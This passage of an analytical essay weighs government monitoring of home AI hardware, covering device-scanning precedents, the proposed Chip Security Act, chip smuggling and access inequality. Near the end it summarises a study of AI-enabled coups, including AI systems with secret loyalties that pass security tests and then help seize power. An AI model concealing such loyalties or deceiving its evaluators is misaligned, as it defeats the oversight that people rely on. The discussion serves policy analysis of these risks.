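This reply is strong for known abuse images and warnings to children. The remaining disagreement is mostly about institutions. Abelson and colleagues doubt that companies, charities and auditors would withstand pressure from a determined government. Levy and Robinson expect the legal and political problems to be harder than the technical ones, but think they can be solved.

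The safeguards would carry over only partly to AI monitoring. They might work better for a list of banned models than for abuse images, because open-weight models are public files and a government could publish the whole list for anyone to check. Auditing a classifier that reads conversations would be much harder, because nobody can tell from its parameters exactly what it will flag. Abelson and colleagues give the example of Europol, the EU's police agency, which scans text for about 5,000 words associated with drugs and guns. If the same list were used on everyone's phone, it would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers.

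The warning for children doesn't carry over well to AI monitoring either. Someone planning an attack with a local model owns the computer and has a strong reason to disable the software. Levy and Robinson admit that tampering is a problem in that situation.

They also object to systems that tell the police an AI has flagged someone but don't share the content that led to the flag. They argue that the police couldn't justify surveillance or an arrest with a tip that someone is "probably involved in something dodgy". Level 3 monitoring of AI would produce such tips, so their objection implies that a government would have to investigate further or move to Level 4 before acting.

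### Four years of negotiation in Europe

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, which critics call Chat Control, that included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages for child abuse material. Only the sender and recipient can read these messages, so the scanning would have to take place on users' devices rather than on a company's servers.

In November 2025 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, dropped the plan's explicit obligation to scan all private messages. Critics quoted by Tsai said the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily". By December 2026 the negotiators had provisionally excluded all end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

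Companies may still choose to scan messages that aren't end-to-end encrypted, usually on their own servers. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that the EU renewed this permission in July. It now lasts until 3 April 2028.

The EU institutions disagree about whether the permanent rules should let services scan everyone voluntarily or make them scan suspects, according to Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. In late November, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reported that the Parliament insisted on targeted scanning with a judge's permission and that the Council and Commission disagreed. Nearly 600 security and privacy scientists then signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight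 Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The December talks ended without agreement on the issue, according to Lekander (2026), in *EU’s Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*.

The Parliament's approach would affect far fewer innocent people. Applied to AI, it would put oversight software only on the devices of people already under suspicion. But it would do little to find the unknown attackers who worry Bostrom, since the police would have to suspect them first.

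### India backs down and Russia goes ahead

On 28 November 2025, India's government ordered phone makers and importers to preinstall Sanchar Saathi, a state app for reporting fraud and blocking stolen phones. The companies had to ensure that nothing disabled or restricted its functions, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Scraps Phone Security App Order After Public Backlash* (2025). They were also supposed to try to deliver the app through software updates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Telecommunications withdrew directions mandating installation of Sanchar Saathi mobile application*. Simple AI-monitoring software could reach existing computers the same way.

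Opposition parties said the app could be used for snooping. Apple and Google made clear that they wouldn't comply (Ellis-Petersen, 2025, *India revokes order to preload smartphones with state-owned security app*). The government maintained that the app was secure and existed only to protect people from fraud (South First, *After public uproar Centre decides to withdraw order to preload Sanchar Saathi*). The government withdrew the order on 3 December, after five days.

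Officials said "increasing acceptance" had made the order unnecessary, and pointed to about 600,000 new downloads in a day, according to Outlook Business' *DoT Revokes Mandatory Sanchar Saathi Preload on Phones Amid Privacy Backlash*. Telangana Today's *DoT drops compulsory Sanchar Saathi pre-install rule after surge in downloads* (2025) describes this as a tenfold jump. But the order had been national news all week, so many people may have downloaded the app out of curiosity. The companies' refusal seems a more likely reason for the withdrawal, because Apple and Google control the operating systems on nearly all smartphones.

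Since 1 September 2025, every smartphone and tablet sold in Russia has had to include MAX, a messaging app made by the state-controlled internet company VK, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian state Max messenger mandatory across all devices* (2025). The government calls it an essential app, and its designers meant it to work with public services.

TechRadar's *An enormous surveillance potential* reported that technical analyses of MAX found "excessive tracking". According to Verdict, state media replied that MAX asks for fewer permissions than WhatsApp or Telegram. Even if that is true, an app's permissions reveal little about who can obtain its data. DFRLab's *The domestic Russian ‘super-app’ that could create cross-border security risks* (2026) explains that Russian law makes providers store user data and give the security services access, partly through equipment connected to the providers'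 networks. The state doesn't need a hidden scanner on the phone to get this information. Frenkel (2026), in *Conspiracy Theories Are Eclipsing the Real Dangers of Russia’s Messaging App Max*, complains that urban legends about the app distract people from its real dangers.

Sources disagree about whether owners can remove MAX. University of Helsinki's *A digital iron curtain?* says the app "cannot be uninstalled", but ateo.digital's *Mandatory preinstallation of MAX* says that owners can usually remove or disable it, depending on the device, and don't have to register. Removing the app helps only people who can manage without it, and DFRLab reports that the authorities have used tactics besides preinstallation to force people to use it. Reporters Without Borders' *the Kremlin’s messaging app Max is building a digital Iron Curtain* cites pro-Kremlin media as reporting that MAX had nearly 50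 million users by November 2025.

A government could do the same with AI by promoting an official assistant and making the alternatives hard to get. It could then read many people's conversations without inspecting any local models.

### Would AI monitoring go the same way?

| Case | Stated purpose | Closest level of oversight | Technical problem | Use beyond the stated purpose | Reaction and outcome |
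|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Wiretaps on criminals | Level 4, with legal authorisation | Users could defeat police access | None known | Petition and business boycott; dead within three years |
| Green Dam | Protecting children | Level 4 | Websites could take over the computer | Political blocking from the start | Protests; delayed, then dropped for home computers |
| Apple's scanner | Finding known abuse images | Level 4, for photos bound for iCloud | People could create false matches | Never launched | Researchers objected; abandoned by December 2022 |
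| EU proposal | Finding child abuse material | Level 4, for messages | No single system to test | Plan has become narrower | Scientists objected; no agreement by December 2026 |
| Sanchar Saathi | Preventing fraud | Roughly Level 1, though critics feared more | None established | Withdrawn too soon to tell | Companies refused; withdrawn after five days |
| MAX | National messenger and public services | Level 4, within the app | "Excessive tracking" | Security services can obtain data | Criticism at home and abroad; in force |

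These cases contain less direct evidence of function creep, the gradual expansion of a system to new purposes, than critics of monitoring might expect. Green Dam clearly went beyond its stated purpose, but it did so from the beginning. Most of the other plans failed before they could expand, and the European one has become narrower. The fear that AI monitoring would spread to other uses therefore rests more on how easily someone could change the software, and on companies' record of giving in to governments, than on these cases.

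The failures may also give a distorted picture, because controversial schemes attract more attention than uncontroversial ones that work. Abelson and colleagues mention the software in scanners and copiers that stops people from copying banknotes, which blocks one narrow activity and has caused little public anger. Among the ideas for AI, Plan A's redesigned consumer chips resemble this software most, since they would prevent training without reporting what anyone did.

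None of the six cases involved measuring AI workloads, so they can't show whether Level 3 monitoring would work on home computers. They show more about reading people's content, which nearly all of them involved, and about the politics of requiring software on people's devices. Large technology companies and public opposition helped to stop several of the plans, while Russia succeeded with an app whose maker the state controlled. Protecting children is one of the most popular reasons a government can give for surveillance, yet after four years the EU still had no agreement on scanning private messages.

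Fear of AI could change that. If governments waited until AI had caused substantial harm, as in "Last-minute Wake-up", people might accept software they would have rejected a year earlier. Governments would then have little time to test the software before requiring it. India gave phone makers 90 days to install Sanchar Saathi. The Michigan researchers published their first warning about Green Dam less than three weeks before every new PC in China was supposed to include it.

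## How far do existing laws on chips reach?

American law restricts where companies can send powerful chips, but it doesn't make people report the computers they keep at home. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in early December 2026, would also make companies keep track of AI chips after export. The detailed version that a House member offered in June doesn't cover gaming cards or chips inside the United States.

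The act and the related export rules aim to keep advanced chips away from China and some other countries, not to learn what individuals do with AI. But they involve official ways of locating chips and identifying their users, so their wording shows how much would have to change before the same system covered home computers.

### Why a gaming card can count as an advanced chip

American export rules classify advanced chips under the number 3A090, and computers and other equipment containing them under 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on a score, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the most tightly controlled group.

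The RTX 5090's score uses half its advertised speed, because NVIDIA's figure assumes that the card can skip half of the calculations. The card reaches that speed with four-bit numbers, so it scores 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4, or about 6,700, compared with about 15,800 for an H100. That score is high enough for export rules to restrict sales of the RTX 5090 in China, even though it is a gaming card. In January 2025 NVIDIA launched a slower version for Chinese customers, the RTX 5090 D, which scores about 4,750. Astral Codex Ten's readers had predicted that manufacturers would respond to limits this way.

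These export rules control shipments. They don't require a card to report its location or activity, and someone who buys one in an American shop and keeps it in the country has no dealings with the export authorities.

The first Senate version of the Chip Security Act, from May 2025, would have added location checks to products in these classes. News reports said it would cover top gaming cards, so a gamer in Germany might have owned a graphics card that had to prove its location. Later drafts removed this possibility in two steps. A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), let the Secretary of Commerce narrow the definition to products marketed for AI data centres. Representative Bill Huizenga's June 2026 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), excludes anything "not designed or marketed for use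 in a data center". It also requires the Secretary to keep updating the definition so that it covers only data-centre products, which means the Secretary couldn't add gaming cards by regulation.

This exemption depends on what the product is for, not on how someone uses it. A company could fill a data centre with gaming cards and stay outside the tracking rule. A second-hand H100 would still count as a data-centre product if someone ran it at home. The desktop tower with a data-centre-class chip, described earlier, is harder to classify because NVIDIA sells the whole machine for use at a desk.

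### What the Chip Security Act would require

Under the June amendment, the Secretary would have to make sure that each covered chip had a "chip security mechanism", meaning some reliable way to check whether anyone had illegally diverted it. The mechanism could take any of these forms:

- **Audits:** inspectors periodically visit the buyer's site or count the chips there.
- **Attestations:** an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, periodically confirms that all the chips are accounted for. An American company would have to show that it kept secure control of them, including during repair and disposal.
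- **Location pings:** the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, using software or firmware.
- **Other methods:** the Secretary could accept anything else that shows with "significant confidence" that the chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination.

These options place very different requirements on the chip. An audit or attestation needs no new software, so the act could take effect without any chip reporting its own location.

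Audits might be easy to cheat. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move chips or other evidence before inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection doesn't require any, and the word "periodic" is still in the June wording.

The duty would apply when someone exports a covered chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. The last case could affect individuals, such as a hobbyist in Germany who bought a used H100 from a local company. The Secretary could keep a record of the chip's location and current user, so the hobbyist's name might end up in an American government database. The act wouldn't cover an American who bought the same chip from a company in Ohio.

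The deadlines run from the day the act becomes law:

| Time after the act becomes law | What the Secretary must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on which mechanisms to use |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| Two years, then yearly for three years | Report on possible improvements |
| Up to two years after a study of improvements | Require stronger mechanisms, if appropriate |

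The first version allowed only 180 days for the initial requirement. The requirement has also become weaker. In July 2025 the text required "location verification". The version a House committee approved in March 2026 required reliable checks on diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires these checks only to the extent that the Secretary's own recommendations support them.

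It also says that the act doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop it working outside an approved area. Nor does the act direct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to apply its rules to chips in the United States. These clauses limit what the act requires, but they don't take away the Secretary's powers under other laws.

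### How close is it to becoming law?

The bill gained support as evidence of smuggling grew. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March. A week earlier, prosecutors had accused a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a server manufacturer, of diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. By mid-July, senators planned to include the act in a package of changes to the annual defence bill, according to a news report that Senator Jim Banks' office republished as *Tech* (2026).

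A senior House Republican released the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 8 December 2026. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The House could vote on the bill that week, but it had not yet become law. The details above come from the June amendment, and negotiators may have changed some of them before December. If the President signed the bill before the end of the year and the June deadlines were unchanged, companies would have to start using the mechanisms by late 2027.

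### Can chipmakers do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, told *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he summed up their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story.

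The technical work described earlier supports Foster's recollection, since researchers had already built a basic location check for the H100. His recollection alone would be weak evidence because he wants the bill to pass. The association's objection applies mainly to the pings. The act would also accept equipment counts and signed declarations, which companies have long produced.

Pings are less certain to catch smugglers. A smuggler may keep a chip offline or alter its firmware, which a cooperative customer won't do. The June amendment partly addresses this by letting the Commerce Department require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. A missing reply would then prompt questions, but it wouldn't show where the chip had gone.

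### NVIDIA's objections and China's suspicions

NVIDIA had been arguing publicly against built-in controls for over a year before Foster's interview. In August 2025 it published a statement saying that its chips had no backdoors (hidden means of access) or kill switches and should never have them. It argued that hackers could exploit any such feature, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. It did not object to optional software that the owner controls.

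NVIDIA had a commercial reason to be clear about this. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that the H20 had a backdoor. Congress hadn't yet passed any tracking law, so the proposal alone had given a foreign government a reason, or at least an excuse, to question the product.

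The June amendment reflects some of these worries. Besides the clauses on kill switches and geofencing, it requires the Secretary to compare American chips with their foreign competitors every year. The Secretary could waive the act's requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met, but would have to send Congress a detailed justification at least 30 days beforehand.

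NVIDIA has since moved towards tracking, at least for some customers. Fleet Intelligence, the tracking tool described earlier, was optional when NVIDIA announced it in December 2025. Less than a year later, NVIDIA said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. A voluntary monitoring tool can therefore become compulsory for some customers through company policy, without a vote in Congress. But those customers are businesses with data centres, and nothing similar has happened to owners of gaming cards.

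### Rules for people who rent chips

Tracking a chip's location doesn't help if someone in a forbidden country can use the chip over the internet. Two American rules from 2026 address this through checks on who the customer is.

In January the Commerce Department agreed to consider exports to China of some advanced AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H200, case by case instead of normally refusing them. The conditions included checks on who would use the chips, even remotely. The department still normally refuses to license exports to China of NVIDIA's faster Blackwell data-centre chips. The December defence bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to a former White House official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld.

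The second rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places count too. The Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), says it wants to stop people getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned businesses.

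To follow the rule, a data centre has to find out who a customer is, who owns it and roughly how much computing power it uses, but doesn't have to read the customer's prompts. The rule is aimed at companies using a lot of computing power, not a student renting one graphics card for a weekend, but data centres may ask many customers for identification to find those few companies. Home users of local AI avoid these checks because they aren't renting anything. If a treaty made some of them move their hardware into a data centre, as the notes to the MIRI draft suggest, they might have to identify themselves to keep using it.

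### What would have to change to reach a home computer?

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America. This is closer to Buterin's weekly permission than to a location check. The bill could also reach further than the Chip Security Act, because a licence to operate a chip need not depend on whether the chip is exported.

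| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Level of oversight | Change needed to cover an American's home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export classifications | In force | Partly Level 1, for some foreign buyers | Apply to ownership as well as export |
| Chip Security Act, June text | Related tracking rules in the defence bill; not yet law | Levels 1 and 2, for exported data-centre chips | Cover chips inside the country and end the data-centre limit |
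| January rule on sales to China | Issued | Level 1, for buyers and remote users | Apply to domestic owners |
| November rule on remote use | In force | Level 1, plus the amount of computing used | Cover people who use their own hardware |
| Foster's planned licences | Not yet introduced | Permission to run, probably with Level 1 | Apply inside the country and count personal hardware as "advanced" |

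The June text comes closer to covering gaming cards owned abroad than those owned in the United States. If Congress passed it, Congress could later bring newly exported gaming cards under the act by deleting the data-centre exclusion. To cover a gaming computer in Ohio, Congress would also have to create a duty that didn't depend on export and decide who carried it out. The act relies on companies that design, sell or manage chips and already keep records of them. For a home computer, either the manufacturer would have to build in a check before selling it, or the owner would have to answer to the government directly. Either requirement could face a constitutional challenge.

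Levels 3 and 4 would need a bigger change. The July 2025 redraft of the bill still referred to studying "workload verification methods", which would show what kind of work a chip was doing. The June 2026 text does not, although it lets the Secretary study other ways to prevent unauthorised use. It has no provision for access to prompts or files. Officials can use a chip's location and holder to tell whether it was smuggled, so a law against smuggling gives them little reason to look at what the chip computes.

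## Who would still have capable AI if citizens were monitored?

A law that covered home gaming computers would restrict their owners, but not everyone with capable AI. The government would probably exempt its own agencies, licensed companies would keep their best models, and criminals and hostile states would ignore the law. People who obeyed it could end up with weaker AI than those who were exempt or ignored it, a gap called access asymmetry.

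Monitoring alone, such as a register of graphics cards (Level 1) or a location check (Level 2), leaves the owner's AI as good as before. The gap appears when a rule also limits something, such as how many chips a person may own, whether a chip can train models, or which questions a model may answer. It can also appear indirectly, if people stop using a local model because officials might read what they type. The objection is therefore much stronger against Level 4 software that blocks answers than against a sales register.

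### Governments

An ordinary law on personal devices would not restrict the state's own data centres, whereas the main purpose of a treaty on data centres is to bind governments. Scher and colleagues, for example, designed their draft agreement so that the United States and China could check on each other. However, governments might not comply with such a treaty.

Barnett sees two ways a government might keep unmonitored AI after a ban. It could stockpile chips if it expected the ban, or it could refuse to let anyone track the chips in its military data centres. Even an honest government would find it hard to convince its rivals that it had no classified AI research programme or that its secret bases held no AI chips.

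A treaty could still work despite these problems. Barnett thinks other countries could handle a few defectors through diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and satellite images and supply-chain records could help reveal hidden sites without a visit. Barnett also points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But chips are smaller and far more numerous than missiles, so START is better evidence that rivals can agree to inspections than that inspections would find everything.

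Secret cheating could become more rewarding the longer a treaty lasted. Plan A would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but let countries keep adding chips. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, calculates the effect in its critique *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. Two tenfold increases by 2033 would make it 25 times faster, and four by 2040 would make it 625 times faster. An explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. A government that broke the deal in secret might have a decisive lead before anyone could respond.

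Plan A tries to deter this by putting each country's data centres where its rival can destroy them. But countries would also keep some chips in "cold storage", which this threat wouldn't cover. According to Forethought, the United States would hold 80% of the stored compute, China 8% and everyone else 12%, matching their shares before the deal. If the two rivals destroyed each other's active data centres, China would go from about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. So even a plan meant to spread AI widely would leave governments with official reserves of compute that no citizen could have.

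Monitoring laptops would not stop a government that can hide thousands of AI chips from developing dangerous AI, because it doesn't need other people's gaming graphics cards. If the aim is to keep dangerous AI from hostile states, the objection to monitoring individuals is correct.

### Criminals and smugglers

A criminal could avoid a rule on new devices by using an old, offline computer to run a model downloaded before the rule began. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop a dangerous model from spreading if only a small group had copies. If thousands of people had downloaded it and it ran on an unmonitored cluster, preventing its use could become "effectively impossible". Criminals could also download newer open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones.

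Data-centre chips are harder to get, but smugglers have obtained them on a large scale. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including the Super Micro Computer co-founder mentioned earlier, with conspiring to send servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia posed as the customer and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and a shipping company repacked them in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

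The defendants allegedly fooled auditors by filling storage sites with thousands of dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection, security cameras filmed two men preparing the dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial numbers. One of them, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, as Freifeld (2026) reported in October in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

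At 2025 prices, $510 million would have bought about 16,000 H100s, a thousand times the number that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. The real number of chips was probably different, because a server's price includes other parts and these servers may have held different chips.

Prosecutors have also charged four people living in the United States over exports of NVIDIA GPUs, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. In a separate case, three people allegedly tried to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

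All these cases involve exports to China. They are good evidence that people will evade chip controls when a rich customer is paying, but much weaker evidence that a fraudster or a terrorist cell could get hundreds of H100s. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so a government that tracked hardware through sales and bank records could miss them.

Even if criminals will have capable AI anyway, controls can still be useful by limiting how many copies they can run. A criminal with 16 H100s could run one copy of a top open-weight model, while a data centre with 100,000 could run 6,250. For work that depends on quantity, such as searching millions of computers for security flaws, the data centre is far more dangerous, and it is much easier to find. But a single copy might be enough for someone who needs only one set of instructions for a biological weapon. The difference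 in scale is therefore a strong argument for controlling data centres but a poor one for monitoring homes.

Controls can also help without stopping everyone. The alleged Super Micro scheme needed a false customer, forged documents, brokers and a warehouse full of fakes, and the most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The effort and the risk of prison have probably deterred other smugglers, although nobody can count them. Avoiding oversight software at home would be much easier, because an old graphics card would be enough.

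### Companies and their partners

Some companies already have AI that the public can't use. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, but not to the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon to people who might misuse them. Anthropic set up the programme, Project Glasswing, to give defenders "a head start". Its first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

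In December, access to the latest version of Mythos was still restricted to vetted security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Outside the restricted subjects, the two versions are almost equally good. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. People who can't get Mythos therefore miss out on help with hacking and some biology, but they still have an AI that is about as capable at other work.

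Vetted users are also monitored. By default, Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention to check for misuse. Businesses with privileged access to AI may accept this as a condition of a contract, whereas a law on personal devices would impose monitoring on people who gain nothing in return.

A government can also take a model away from a company's customers. The temporary block on Claude Fable mentioned earlier began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Ten days before the order, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Mythos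 5 to some American organisations. By then, any partner that relied on it had been without it for almost three weeks, even if it had done nothing wrong.

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their AI's findings as well as to their models. The AI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments. The companies said in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had told the government about the weaknesses and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but warned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country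 or a few labs. Secrecy may give engineers time to replace the weak methods, but until they do, the public depends on methods whose weaknesses only a few institutions understand.

These restrictions already make access to AI unequal, though none of them involved a personal device. Societies accept similar inequality elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules with American controls on Xanax, an anxiety drug. Factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax must register and accept inspections, while most other people don't notice the controls. The comparison works well for chip factories but less well for access to models, because a patient can get Xanax by seeing a doctor, while someone who isn't a scientist or a security professional has no similar way to get Mythos.

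Monitoring homes could make this inequality worse. People Anthropic turns away can still run a weaker open-weight model without anyone's permission. A rule that blocked such models on personal devices would remove the main alternative for people a company hasn't approved.

### Losing AI that people could use for defence

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made an influential case for giving everyone access to powerful models. He was responding to proposals to license AI developers, not to a plan for watching home computers, but he thought that one would lead to the other. His argument goes like this:

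1. A general-purpose AI model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that it won't be used to cause harm.
2. Regulators who insist on safety must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a limited service, such as a chatbot.
3. If AI becomes extremely powerful, anyone with the full model will have a huge advantage. Others will try to steal it, bribe someone for it or train their own, and a model is only a set of numbers that is easy to copy.
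4. Big companies, governments and organised crime will end up as the "haves". Everyone else will be a "have-not", with no comparable AI for protection.

Howard concludes that wide access is safer because most people don't want to hurt anyone. If security experts and biologists everywhere could study the best models, many more people would look for dangers and ways to counter them. He also warns that if nearly everyone relied on a few companies, a single failure could affect all of them.

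His third step looks less certain than it did in 2023. Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which even the smallest company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest could afford. Astral Codex Ten considers a cost of $10 billion possible by 2030, which is more than that company's yearly revenue of $7 billion, by Howard's figures. If so, fewer organisations could train their own models, and criminals would have to steal models or use published ones. The "haves" would be a smaller group than Howard expected, with less reason to worry about the criminals among them and more reason to worry about the companies.

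His conclusion also depends on what people are defending against. Extra defenders help a lot with software, because one person can find a flaw and everybody can install the fix. They help less against an engineered virus, which may be much easier to make than to stop, as Barnett and Scher argued.

Project Glasswing supports Howard's claim that defenders need powerful AI, but it also supports the reply that not all of them need to have it. By June 2026 the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. When a company such as Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, its customers are safer without having used Mythos themselves. For most households, a security update is a better defence than a model that can find flaws but needs an expert to use it.

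Only about 200 partners have early access, though, counting the first 50 and the 150 added in June. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools, so the partners are at most 0.1% of them. Finding flaws has also become quicker than checking and repairing them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so the head start may end before many of the repairs are ready.

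The people most likely to suffer from a rule on personal devices are those such programmes tend to miss. Volunteers maintain a lot of widely used software on their own computers, and a journalist might want to check a suspicious file without sending a source's documents to a company. Everyone else would lose little protection if the government restricted local models, because they could usually ask an online assistant whether a message was a scam. But a rule that covered everyone would treat both groups alike unless officials ran a vetting scheme for individuals.

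### Power in exempt institutions

The second harm is that the government and the companies it licensed might use AI to gain power over everyone else. Even if no criminals evaded the rule, only the government and these companies would have the most capable AI.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the most extreme version in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an analysis that Forethought published. People who seize power have always needed help from others. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to carry them out, and both can refuse. AI that is more capable than humans could make that help unnecessary, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy. The analysis describes three ways this could happen:

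- **Open loyalty:** A head of state or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Nobody is left who might refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty:** The leaders of an AI project build systems that secretly serve them. Military robots, for instance, could pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them.
- **Exclusive access:** A few senior people control AI that is far better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking. They use it to gain more and more power until they can take over.

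Exclusive access is closest to the problem discussed here, and the 2026 restrictions are a mild example of how it could start. A few companies and officials decide who may use the best hacking model, and they have good reasons to keep the list short. The danger would grow if the model were much more capable and nobody outside the group could check how its members used it. Barnett also expects AI companies to gain more political power and warns that they might use their own models to influence public opinion.

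Open-weight models on home computers would be a poor defence against a coup, because the coup scenarios involve AI that is more capable than humans and runs in data centres, while home computers run much weaker models. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing the most advanced systems with several independent groups, checking them for secret loyalties, and having governments buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. A parliament, a court or a rival company with comparable AI would be a much stronger check than millions of people with gaming graphics cards. Their analysis is therefore a good argument for watching the exempt institutions closely, but only a modest one for leaving every personal device unmonitored.

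Personal devices still matter for people's independence. Barnett recommends that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power over the internet. This would keep the hardware where inspectors could find it, but a small research group would need a cloud company's permission to work. If the same policy spread to gaming cards, individuals would need that permission too. A government that read their prompts could also learn a great deal about its opponents.

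### Would an unrestricted race be worse?

Supporters of controls reply that power wouldn't be spread evenly without controls either. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think this risk is greater on the current path. They warn that advanced AI could help governments carry out mass surveillance, spread propaganda and run police states.

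Astral Codex Ten argues that if AI doesn't escape human control, the AI race will probably end with one company winning, much as Google won internet search. The winner would gain far more than Google did, because AI could replace human workers and the company could collect much of the money that now goes to wages. Its government would then want a share of the power, and might take over the company or gradually merge with it. Ordinary people would have little say in either case.

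Plan A is supposed to prevent this by letting several countries reach the same level of AI together. Companies would have to publish their research, so any other company with enough compute could build a comparable model. Plan A forecasts that in 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. That would give citizens more choice of provider than a race with a single winner, though they would have no new open-weight models.

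A government could adopt only half of Plan A. Astral Codex Ten supports the plan but admits that a less idealistic government might ban open-weight models without making companies publish their research. Citizens would lose access to those models while the leading companies kept their research secret. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would begin with only the United States and China on its governing council, partly so that the council could change the rules quickly. If those two governments abused their position, other countries would have few ways to stop them.

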